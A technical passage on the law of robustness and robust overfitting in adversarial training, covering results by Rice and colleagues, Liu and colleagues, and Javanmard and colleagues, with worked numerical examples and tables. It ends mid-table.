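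The law of robustness is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant, so a single point with a large enough gradient shows that a network satisfies it. The largest sampled gradient can supply that point, but the bound may be too low for this to be an informative test. For the CIFAR-10 network with 609,080 parameters, √(nd/p) is 15.9 for inputs of length about 1, or 0.29 for pixel values between 0 and 1, while the sampled gradient norm was 106. Normalising the pixels, as is common, would change the comparison by only a small factor, and the constants omitted from √(nd/p) lower the bound further. A network this far above the bound provides no evidence about whether √(nd/p) is the right rate.

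Showing that a trained network comes close to the bound requires a guaranteed upper bound on L. Averages over inputs, such as those of Gamba and Yang, do not provide one, and neither do bounds for a ball around one image. The product of norms does, but it is far too loose for ordinary deep networks. It may be off by 40 orders of magnitude, whereas the law predicts that quadrupling the parameters only halves the minimum L. Semidefinite bounds are tight enough for some small fully connected networks, and the product is much tighter when a network's layers are orthogonal. In either case, the comparison also requires a known noise level, the clean training error, and a loss such as squared error that fixes the scale of the output.

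## Why robust test error can rise while training error falls

In many adversarial training experiments, robust test error falls at first and then rises until training ends, while robust training error keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. One possible explanation, suggested by the law of robustness, is that the network fits label noise late in training, which raises the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Several observations are consistent with this explanation, but none establishes that the Lipschitz constant causes robust overfitting.

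### The best checkpoint comes before the end

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how common the effect is. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than an ordinary one. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. After 100 epochs they divided the learning rate, the size of each weight update, by ten. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly afterwards and then climbed to 51.4%. The same thing happened on other data sets:

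| Data set | Norm and radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean test error, best checkpoint → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
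| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose. ImageNet is an exception, but for that dataset Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, and its errors fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

Robust training error falls almost to zero. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a slightly deeper wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured a robust training accuracy of 99.57%. The final network resists attacks on nearly all its training images but on only about half of the test images.

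Changing the learning rate more gradually did not prevent robust overfitting, and it gave a worse best checkpoint than a sudden drop did. The perturbation radius matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports that robust overfitting is relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger radii.

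### How much early stopping recovers

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest error on data held out from training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest for any checkpoint was 46.7%. Early stopping therefore gives almost all of its benefit without using the test set to choose the checkpoint.

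Early stopping improved ordinary adversarial training as much as several years of work on better training methods had. TRADES, for example, had a published robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, measured at an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture under the same attack.

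They also tried common remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18:

| Method | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute values of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout (hiding a square patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

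Adding extra images was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping, and it did so only at the best checkpoint. With these images, robust test error varied by almost ten percentage points between epochs instead of rising steadily, which explains the high final average.

### Label noise as an explanation

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level σ² could avoid the law of robustness, and they regard the experiments of Rice and colleagues as empirical confirmation.

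Once the training error is below σ², every further decrease raises the lower bound on L. If L rises along with the bound, the same perturbation can change the output more, and an attacker may succeed on more test images.

Two observations agree with this account. First, clean test error stayed nearly constant on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and greater steepness would help an attacker without necessarily changing any prediction on clean images. Second, robust overfitting is milder at a small radius ρ. An attacker can cause a change of at most Lρ, so an increase in L should do less harm when ρ is small.

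But Rice and colleagues did not measure L or estimate the noise level σ². They chose checkpoints by robust error on held-out images, and the training error at those checkpoints may be far from σ². It is also unclear what σ² is for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the clean test error of reasonably good models, which is a couple of per cent on MNIST.

L also need not rise when its lower bound does. If L is 100 when the bound is 1, it can stay at 100 while the bound doubles. This is realistic, because the gradients that Khromov and Singh measured on CIFAR-10 were already far above √(nd/p). Even if L does rise, the steepest region may contain no data and lie outside the attacker's reach, as in the clipped line example.

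Doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its parameters, which halves √(nd/p). When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, the rise from best to final robust test error shrank only from 8.2 to 7.0 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the law does not predict errors in percentage points, but it gives no sign that robust overfitting follows the bound closely.

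### An extension of the law to robust training error

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) develops the noise explanation furthest. It extends the law from clean to robust training error and applies it to training examples of different difficulty.

Their inputs come from a mixture of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, and each distribution has its own noise level. A higher noise level stands for harder examples. Suppose that all n training examples come from one of these distributions, and that the other assumptions of the original law hold. Define

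γ = σ² + h² − C

If γ is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L ≥ (γ/128) · √( nd / (cQ) ), where Q = p log(4WJ/γ) − log(δ/2 − 2 exp(−nγ²/2048))

For a large network the first part of Q dominates, so the bound is of order γ√(nd/p) up to logarithms. The three terms of γ are:

- σ², the noise level of the distribution that supplied the examples;
- C, the squared robust training error;
- h, a number that measures how far an attacker can always move the output at a training input.

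For a network f and a training input xᵢ, let hᵢ be the largest number such that the attacker can produce every output between f(xᵢ) − hᵢ and f(xᵢ) + hᵢ with perturbations inside the radius. Then h is the smallest hᵢ over all training inputs and all networks in the class whose robust training error is at most C.

The reason for adding h² is that the attacker can always push the output at least h further from the label. The robust loss on each example is therefore at least

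( |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| + h )² ≥ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + h²

Averaging over the examples shows that the clean training error is at most C − h², which equals σ² − γ. The theorem is therefore the original law with γ in place of ε, up to constants. For example, if σ² = 0.36, C = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the clean training error is at most 0.19 and γ is 0.17. Measuring the clean training error directly and applying the original law gives a bound at least as strong, up to constants.

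Liu and colleagues conclude that the bound on L rises as C falls during training, that it is higher for noisier examples, and that for a fixed C it rises with the perturbation radius, because a larger radius can only increase h. The first two conclusions carry over from the original law. The third is weak for large networks. h is defined by a minimum over a class of networks, and the inequality above implies that h² is at most the robust training error of any network in that class. If one of them fits the training set almost perfectly under attack, h is close to zero at that radius, and γ is then close to σ² − C. So the theorem does not explain why robust overfitting is worse at large radii.

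A corollary covers training sets that mix easy and hard examples. It applies the bound to each group separately, using that group's number of examples, noise level and robust training error, and takes the largest result. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong in an easy group and 10% in a hard group, so that σ² is about 0.04 for the easy group and 0.36 for the hard one. Early in training, the robust training error might be 0.02 on the easy group and 0.5 on the hard one. Only the easy group then gives a bound, with γ = 0.02 if h = 0. Once both errors are near zero, γ is about 0.04 for the easy group and 0.36 for the hard one, so the hard examples determine the bound.

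### Training on easy and hard images

To test the role of difficulty, Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all training epochs. The easiest images of a class look alike, while the hardest are unusual and sometimes ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random ones or the 10,000 hardest. Each set had 1,000 images per class, and the ℓ∞ attack radius was 8/255.

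Robust test error rose late in training with random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the network's accuracy on attacked test images stayed close to chance, and neither longer training nor other optimisers helped. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with unperturbed images or a one-step attack, training on even the hardest 10,000 images gave useful test accuracy, so the failure was not simply due to unusual images being poor training data.

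In a network trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. The loss on harder groups fell fastest late in training, while robust test error was rising. This timing is only a correlation, but together with the experiments on subsets it is good evidence that fitting hard images contributes to robust overfitting. However, adding hard images to the training set still lowered robust test error when Liu and colleagues used early stopping.

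The evidence about the Lipschitz constant is much weaker. Exact computation was out of reach, so they calculated upper bounds with the method of Scaman and Virmaux:

| Training images | Upper bound on L, radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 5.9 × 10⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| 10,000 random | 2.9 × 10⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁵ |
| 10,000 hardest | 7.2 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁶ |

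The upper bounds also rose during training in all three cases. For the whole training set, the upper bound was close to that of the easy subset early on and close to that of the hard subset later. Liu and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theorem, and they are. But for 10,000 images, 3,072 input dimensions and about 11 million parameters,

√(nd/p) = √(30,720,000 / 11,000,000) ≈ 1.7

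for inputs of length about 1, before the noise factor and the constants reduce it. The smallest upper bound at radius 8/255 is nearly 90,000 times as large.

Upper bounds on L cannot confirm a theorem that bounds L from below, because the true constant can lie anywhere below them. All three networks could have L = 100, or the network trained on easy images could have the largest L. An upper bound smaller than the theorem's lower bound would contradict the theorem, but these upper bounds are far too large for that. They are also very loose for deep networks, and they depend on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the predictions.

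For linear classifiers, Liu and colleagues avoided the Lipschitz constant altogether and calculated robust test error directly. The inputs of the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at rη and −rη, where η is a direction of length 1 and a small r makes the examples hard. Adversarial training settles on some direction. If g is the cosine of the angle between this direction and η, the error on new examples under ℓ2 attacks of radius ρ is

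P( Z > rg − ρ ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable

Training on harder examples gives a smaller g. Suppose that test examples have r = 3, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.7 after training on hard ones. Without an attacker, the errors are 0.3% and 1.8%. With ρ = 1, they are 4.5% and 13.6%, so the same misalignment adds much more error under attack. The effect comes from the classifier's direction, not its steepness, since multiplying its weights by any positive number changes neither error.

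### Other work on hard examples

If fitting hard examples raises robust test error, training that avoids fitting them should lower it. In the 2021 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training. The basic method had a robust accuracy of 44.48% under AutoAttack. Giving hard images less weight raised it to 46.15%, and replacing each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own past outputs raised it to 51.17%. With the second change, the network no longer has to reproduce a label to which it repeatedly assigns low probability, so the improvement is consistent with wrong or ambiguous labels being part of the problem, though softer targets may also help in other ways.

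Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, likewise report that their method benefits from hard examples while avoiding the harm those examples do. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, compared weak attacks, which did not lead to robust overfitting, with strong ones, which did. The weak attacks produced mainly examples with a small loss, while losses under the strong attacks varied more. This difference alone does not show which examples cause robust overfitting.

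### Too few training examples

Robust overfitting involves both a rise in robust test error late in training and a large gap between robust error on training and test images. Early stopping mostly removes the rise, but the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint from Rice and colleagues still has a robust test error of 43.2%. An older explanation for the gap is that robust classification needs more data.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of the d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically of size 1, while s is much larger, at a small multiple of d^(1/4).

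The learner estimates θ with w, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples, and predicts the sign of w · x. Each coordinate of w has an error of about s/√n. These errors are random and largely cancel on a clean input, so the score y(w · x) is about d. One training example is enough to get a clean error of at most 1%.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by ρ makes all the errors count in the same direction. This lowers the score by ρ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, or about ρ · d · s/√n when the errors are larger than θ itself. The attacker wins if this exceeds d, which happens when

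n < ρ²s², a number of order ρ²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that if ρ is at most 1/4, about ρ²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. With fewer than a constant times ρ²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. Inputs with a hundred times as many dimensions therefore need about ten times as many examples for the same ρ, whereas one example is still enough without an attacker.

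In this model, the two classes hardly overlap in high dimensions, so the label noise level σ² is practically zero and the law of robustness gives no useful bound. Rescaling w can give the classifier any Lipschitz constant. The gap between clean and robust error therefore requires neither label noise nor a particular Lipschitz constant.

The need for more data depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding such a threshold to a network sharply reduced the number of training images it needed.

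This may be why robust overfitting is less of a problem on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues trained an MNIST network that had about 90% robust test accuracy, with only a small gap between robust training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their wide ResNet classified every training example correctly under attack but had only 47% robust test accuracy. Rice and colleagues got better results by adding 500,000 images, which also supports the explanation. But it does not explain why robust test error rises late in training, since the number of examples does not change during training.

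### Enough parameters to memorise but not to generalise

Network size may also limit robust generalisation, for reasons unrelated to noise. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of parameters needed for low robust training error with the number needed for low robust test error, assuming that inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart.

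About nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reach low robust training error if the perturbation radius is below r/2. The law requires the same order of parameters for a constant L, but here nd is an upper bound on the size needed. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved is only of order √(nd).

For robust test error, the requirement can be exponential in d even if a flat plane separates the classes. The proof uses a grid of points in the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbours at least 2r apart. Each point gets an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. A classifier can label unperturbed points using the last coordinate alone. But a tiny perturbation can change every point's last coordinate to exactly 1/2, leaving only the grid position to identify the label, so a robust classifier must store an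 arbitrary list of labels.

With r = 0.05 and d = 784, the grid has 10 positions in each of 783 directions, or 10⁷⁸³ points. A network with p parameters can produce only a limited variety of labellings of these points. For some labellings, every network with fewer than about 10¹³⁰ parameters (up to a constant), which includes any network of realistic size, has a robust error above a fixed positive level. Yet for every labelling, the distance construction that Yang and colleagues used gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/r and zero robust error.

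Li and colleagues conjecture that this limit, and not a defect of training algorithms, explains the low robust test accuracy seen in practice. The theorem alone is weak evidence for that, because it concerns a worst case in which nearby labels have no pattern, whereas similar photographs usually show similar things. They also considered data on a surface of dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. The size they prove sufficient is then exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, and the size they prove necessary is of order

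(2r√(d/k))^(−k/2)

MNIST has d = 784 and an effective dimension of about 10, so the expression exceeds 1 only if r is below 0.056. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes that Yang and colleagues measured gives r = 0.37, so the lower bound is trivial for MNIST.

### Correct on clean images, memorised under attack

Li and Li ask how a network can combine low clean test error and low robust training error with high robust test error. They start from an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean images but not robust, and change it only within distance ρ of each training input, where the new function always returns that input's label. The new function therefore resists every attack on the training set. New images almost never fall inside these small regions, so on them it is as accurate as the original classifier and no more robust. The change needs only about nd additional parameters, up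 to logarithms, whereas robustness on new images can require exponentially many.

This construction proves that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. Li and Li therefore analysed adversarial training in a simplified image model. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal of strength α whose sign is the label, and the others contain random background. The attacker can change only the signal patch and can remove almost all of the signal. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network whose activation raises its input to a power q of at least 3.

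Training goes through three phases. The network first learns the signal until it classifies clean images correctly. This learning then nearly stops because the attacked signal is too weak to produce a useful gradient. For example, if an attack leaves a tenth of the signal and q is 3, the signal contributes only a thousandth as much to the output as before. Finally, the network memorises the background of each training image, which identifies the label even under attack. Robust training error and clean test error both approach zero, but robust test error ends near 50% or higher because the background of a new image carries no information about its label.

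The labels in this model contain no errors and the only noise is in the background of the inputs, so σ² is zero and the law of robustness does not apply. Memorisation can therefore produce a large robust generalisation gap without the label noise that the law requires. However, the theorem describes the end of training and does not establish that robust test error was lower earlier, so it explains the gap better than it explains the rise in that error.

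Li and Li also simulated the model with 20 training examples and reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. The low robust test accuracy makes the effect look larger than it is, because the simulated attacker could remove the whole signal. This makes the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%.

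*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The network still classified these images correctly without an attack. The paper attributes the loss of robustness to memorised noise that distorts the decision boundary. This explanation agrees with the last phase in Li and Li's model, but the measurements would look the same if the network had become steeper around those images for some other reason.

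## Theorems that tie all three quantities together

For linear regression on Gaussian data, the robust generalisation error is an exact function of the clean error and the Lipschitz constant, and the robust training error has an equally simple expression. For general networks, only inequalities are known. More and colleagues proved one that contains all three quantities. Their bounds do not support their further claim that the perturbation radius changes the order of the law of robustness.

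### An exact formula for linear regression

Let the inputs be Gaussian and let each label y be ⟨x, θ*⟩ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². A linear model f(x) = ⟨x, θ⟩ has the same slope everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant L is the length of θ. An attacker who can move x by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm can change the output by at most ρL. The attacker achieves this maximum by moving x a distance ρ along θ, in whichever direction takes the output further from the label, which raises the error from |y − f(x)| to |y − f(x)| + ρL.

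Write s² for the expected squared error without an attacker. The difference y − f(x) is Gaussian with standard deviation s, so its average size is √(2/π) · s, or about 0.80s. Squaring the attacked error and averaging gives

robust generalisation error = s² + 2√(2/π) · ρLs + ρ²L²

a formula that appears, up to scaling, in the work of Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. With s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the robust generalisation error is 0.34 at L = 1 and 0.73 at L = 4. The general upper bound (s + Lρ)² gives 0.36 and 0.81.

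The attacker does the same thing to the training examples, so the robust training error is the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρL)². If the model fits every label exactly, this average is ρ²L², and subtracting it leaves

robust generalisation gap = s² + 2√(2/π) · ρLs

With the same numbers, the gap is 0.33 at L = 1 and 0.57 at L = 4. Among linear models that fit their training data exactly and have the same clean error, a larger L always means a larger gap.

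The formula also implies a trade-off between clean and robust error. The clean error is smallest at θ = θ*, but Javanmard and colleagues proved that the robust error is smallest at a shorter vector, θ*/(1 + γ) for some positive number γ. Suppose θ* has length 1, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. The model with θ = θ* has a clean error of 0.25 and a robust error of 0.90. The lowest possible robust error is 0.79, at L ≈ 0.73, where the clean error is 0.32. This trade-off would remain even with unlimited training data.

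### Adversarial training of linear models

The gradient of the robust error with respect to θ shows how adversarial training controls L. With c = √(2/π), it equals

(1 + cρL/s) · ∇s² + (ρ² + cρs/L) · ∇L²

The first term reduces the clean error, and the second shrinks the weights. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of θ, has a gradient of the same form but with fixed coefficients. Here the coefficients depend on the ratio L/s.

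Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, identified this ratio as the key statistic for stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial loss. In high dimensions, the error behaves, up to constants, as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that adapt during training. If the ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. Each step uses a new example, so the analysis has no separate training error and no overfitting.

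Javanmard and colleagues studied a fixed training set of n examples. They let n and the dimension d grow in a fixed ratio and reduced adversarial training to an optimisation over five numbers. The solution gives the length of the trained weights and their distance from θ*, and the formula uses these to calculate the clean and robust errors. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions agreed closely with the predictions.

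The effect of adversarial training on clean error depends on the amount of data. With fewer examples than dimensions, training with a small or moderate radius lowered the clean error. With ten examples per dimension, the clean error barely changed at small radii and rose rapidly at larger ones. As the number of examples per dimension grows without limit, adversarial training with a suitable radius reaches the best possible trade-off between clean and robust error.

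Without an attacker, the clean error of least squares shows double descent, with a peak at d = n. Javanmard and colleagues found the same peak after adversarial training, but it moved to larger d/n as the radius grew. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of more parameters from that of higher-dimensional data.

### Random features, where more parameters can hurt

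*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separated the two effects with the random features model, a two-layer network that learns only its output weights. The labels are again a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise. The number of output weights N can now vary while d and n stay fixed.

They first worked out what an attacker can do to such a network. The inputs have a length of about √d, while the radius stays fixed as d grows. A perturbation that is so small in relative terms switches few ReLU units on or off, so the network is almost linear within the attacker's reach, and

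largest error under attack ≈ |y − f(x)| + ρ · ‖∇f(x)‖

The gradient norm is also nearly the same at almost every input. Writing G for this common value, the exact limit that Hassani and Javanmard derived has the same form as the linear formula:

robust generalisation error ≈ s² + 2√(2/π) · ρGs + ρ²G²

So for random features, robust error depends on the slope at typical inputs, which can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant L.

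Hassani and Javanmard then calculated how the error of adversarially trained models changes with N. The true linear function has variance 1, so a model that always outputs zero has a robust error of 1 + σ². With three examples per dimension, they found:

| Perturbation radius | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Double descent, with the lowest error in the largest models |
| Up to 0.5, labels without noise | Lowest error at a finite N above n, then a steady rise |
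| 1 or more | A rise to a peak at some N above n, then a fall that never gets below 1 + σ² |

In the last case, adversarially trained models did worse under attack than a model that always outputs zero. The cause must be overfitting. The zero model has the same expected robust error on training examples and new ones. Adversarial training could have produced it, but instead produced models with lower robust training error. With a smaller radius of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, robust error rose with N over the whole range in one of the plotted settings.

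This does not contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit their training labels below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that fitting the labels so closely may not be desirable under attack. Random features models are also an unfavourable case for large size, since Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of these models does not vanish however many parameters they have.

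### Fitting the noise exactly

When a linear model has far more dimensions d than training examples n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. If the inputs have length about 1 and the labels are pure noise of variance σ², the shortest θ that fits every label is roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its length is about σ√n.

Take σ = 0.5, n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000. The model has L ≈ 50. A new input is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the output there is close to zero and the clean error is 0.2525, almost equal to the noise level of 0.25. With ρ = 0.1, however, the robust generalisation error is

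0.25 + 2√(2/π) · 5 · 0.5 + 25 ≈ 29

The model predicts new inputs almost as well as possible and is useless under attack.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this happens much more generally. They considered settings of benign overfitting, in which the excess clean error of the shortest θ that fits noisy data tends to zero as n grows. Unless the noise is very small, the length of θ and the robust error at any fixed radius then both tend to infinity, even though the true function has a bounded slope. Without noise, the fitted θ is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer, so the model stays robust. They also proved that, under additional conditions, no strength of ridge penalty keeps both the clean and the robust error small.

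Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving a natural conjecture from the work of Bubeck and Sellke, that extra parameters should make a model more robust when it fits noisy data. The theorem is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which a large number of parameters is necessary for robustness but need not be sufficient, and a linear model has too few. With p = d, the expression √(nd/p) equals √n, and for an exact fit the law's factor ε/σ equals σ. Their product, σ√n, is the Lipschitz constant of the linear model in the example above, which is therefore as small as the law allows for a model of that size, up to constants and logarithms.

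In the example, the robust training error is 25, nearly as large as the robust generalisation error. Adversarial training would have avoided this solution, because outputting zero has a robust training error of 0.25. The theorem of Hao and Zhang describes the danger of fitting clean data exactly, which adversarial training partly remedies.

Several papers have asked how low robust error can be for any method of learning a smooth function from noisy data. They measure the error against the true function, so the noise level does not count towards it. According to Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, the best achievable error is of the order of a sum of two terms: the best clean error and a term for the attack. Below a critical radius, the attack term is negligible. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, give the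 rate for ℓ2 attacks on functions whose derivatives up to order m have a bounded average square:

ρ^(2 min(1, m)) + n^(−2m/(2m + d))

For m = 1, the rate is ρ² + n^(−2/(2 + d)). With n = 50,000, the second term is 0.16 at d = 10 but 0.99 at d = 3,072, so the rate is informative for photographs only if their effective dimension is low.

Hou and colleagues proved that very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime reach this rate with ordinary training on clean data if training stops early. If training continues until the network fits every label, the robust error diverges. They proved that the robust error also diverges for a kernel method that fits noise with narrow spikes. The method's clean error tends to zero because new inputs rarely land on a spike, but an attacker can move inputs onto one.

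*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) covers every method that fits the training data closely, whatever the model. A looser fit still allows the best robust rate, but a close fit can make the robust error much larger, and more training data can make it worse, which the paper calls the curse of sample size. To see how this can happen, suppose each training label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the attacker can move the test input to any of m training inputs that should have the same label. A classifier that reproduces every training label fails if any of the m labels is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^m. This is 65% for m = 10 and 99.5% for m = 50, and m grows with the sample size n.

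This count does not depend on L or p, so neither a smaller Lipschitz constant nor a larger network reduces it. But it requires training inputs within the attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are several times the usual attack radius. An attacker is therefore unlikely to reach a memorised wrong label, and the curse of sample size probably does not explain robust errors on that data set.

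Other theorems show that a classifier can fit noisy labels and still have low robust error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies adversarially trained linear classifiers on two clusters of data. Under moderate perturbations, the classifiers memorise the noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible clean and robust errors. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-layer transformer. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation, the robust training loss vanishes and the robust test error is small; otherwise, adversarial training fails.

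These results concern classification. Large weights do not in themselves harm a classifier, but in regression they directly increase the error. A theorem that related training error and L to robust generalisation error in the same way for both tasks would therefore contradict one of the two sets of results.

### A lower bound on the robust generalisation gap

More and colleagues made the most direct attempt on the open problem. Their central inequality holds for squared error and any function with Lipschitz constant at most L. With R̂ for the clean training error, it states that

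robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)²

The proof combines two bounds. The argument that bounds an attacker's effect on new examples also applies to training examples, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂ + Lρ)². On new examples, the robust error is at least the clean error, which is at least σ² for every function. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the result.

For σ² = 0.25, R̂ = 0.09 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.09 if L = 1. At L = 2 the bound is 0.25 − (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0, and for larger L it is negative. In general, if the training error is σ² − ε, the bound is positive only while

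Lρ < σ − √(σ² − ε)

It would be a mistake to conclude that steep functions have smaller gaps. For linear models that fit every label, the exact gap rises with L while this lower bound falls. At s = σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the values are:

| L | Exact gap of the linear model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The bound becomes weak because the proof allows for an attack that has its full effect on the training examples and none on new ones. No proof that covers all Lipschitz functions can avoid this entirely, because a function can be steep around its training inputs and flat elsewhere, like the bumps that Bubeck and Sellke used.

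The inequality still correctly relates all three quantities. If a network fits its training data below the noise level, and its Lipschitz constant L is small enough for it to resist attacks on its training examples, then its robust test error must be noticeably higher than its robust training error. A small L therefore does not prevent a robust generalisation gap in a network that has fitted noise.

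### From the gap to the law of robustness

To derive a lower bound on L, More and colleagues also need an upper bound on the gap, which they obtain from the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss. Let f⁺(x) and f⁻(x) be the highest and lowest outputs within radius ρ of x. The attacker's best option is always one of these extremes, so the robust loss is the larger of (f⁺(x) − y)² and (f⁻(x) − y)². Both f⁺ and f⁻ have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The class of robust losses is therefore at most eight times as complex as the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L and outputs between −1 and 1.

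In d dimensions, that class has a complexity of order L · n^(−1/d), ignoring smaller terms. Together, the two bounds on the gap give

σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)² ≤ order of L · n^(−1/d)

More and colleagues conclude that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same bound that Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. The conclusion is correct because the theorem of Wu and colleagues covers any function whose clean training error is below the noise level. But the inequality above does not prove it for a fixed positive ρ. In the numerical example, once L reaches 2, the left side is no longer positive and the inequality holds for every n.

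The second part of their analysis considers only functions with a low robust error. It requires the square of the robust loss to average at most r on new examples. For d of at least 3, More and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ all such functions with training error at most σ² − ε satisfy

ε − 2Lρ√(σ² − ε) − L²ρ² ≤ C · ( (1 + LD) · n^(−1/d) + √(r/n) ) + 4√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where D is the diameter of the input region and C depends only on d. Solving for L gives a lower bound that contains both ρ and √(r/n). They infer that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes with these two terms once one looks only at functions that training might actually reach.

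### Does the order really change?

Consider the radius first. If ρ is fixed and n grows, the right side of the inequality tends to zero for any fixed L. The resulting lower bound on L approaches

(σ − √(σ² − ε)) / ρ

and rises no further. In the numerical example this limit is 2. The bound without an attacker, by contrast, keeps growing like n^(1/d).

The functions covered by the first bound must also satisfy the second. Their clean training error is the same, and their clean loss is never larger than their robust loss, so they still meet the condition on r when ρ is set to 0. Their Lipschitz constant therefore has to grow like n^(1/d) whatever the attacker's radius. To compare the two bounds, set ε = 0.16 and σ² = 0.25 and simplify the right side to L · n^(−1/d). For d = 3 the lower bounds on L are:

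| Training examples n | Bound with ρ = 0.1 | Bound with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
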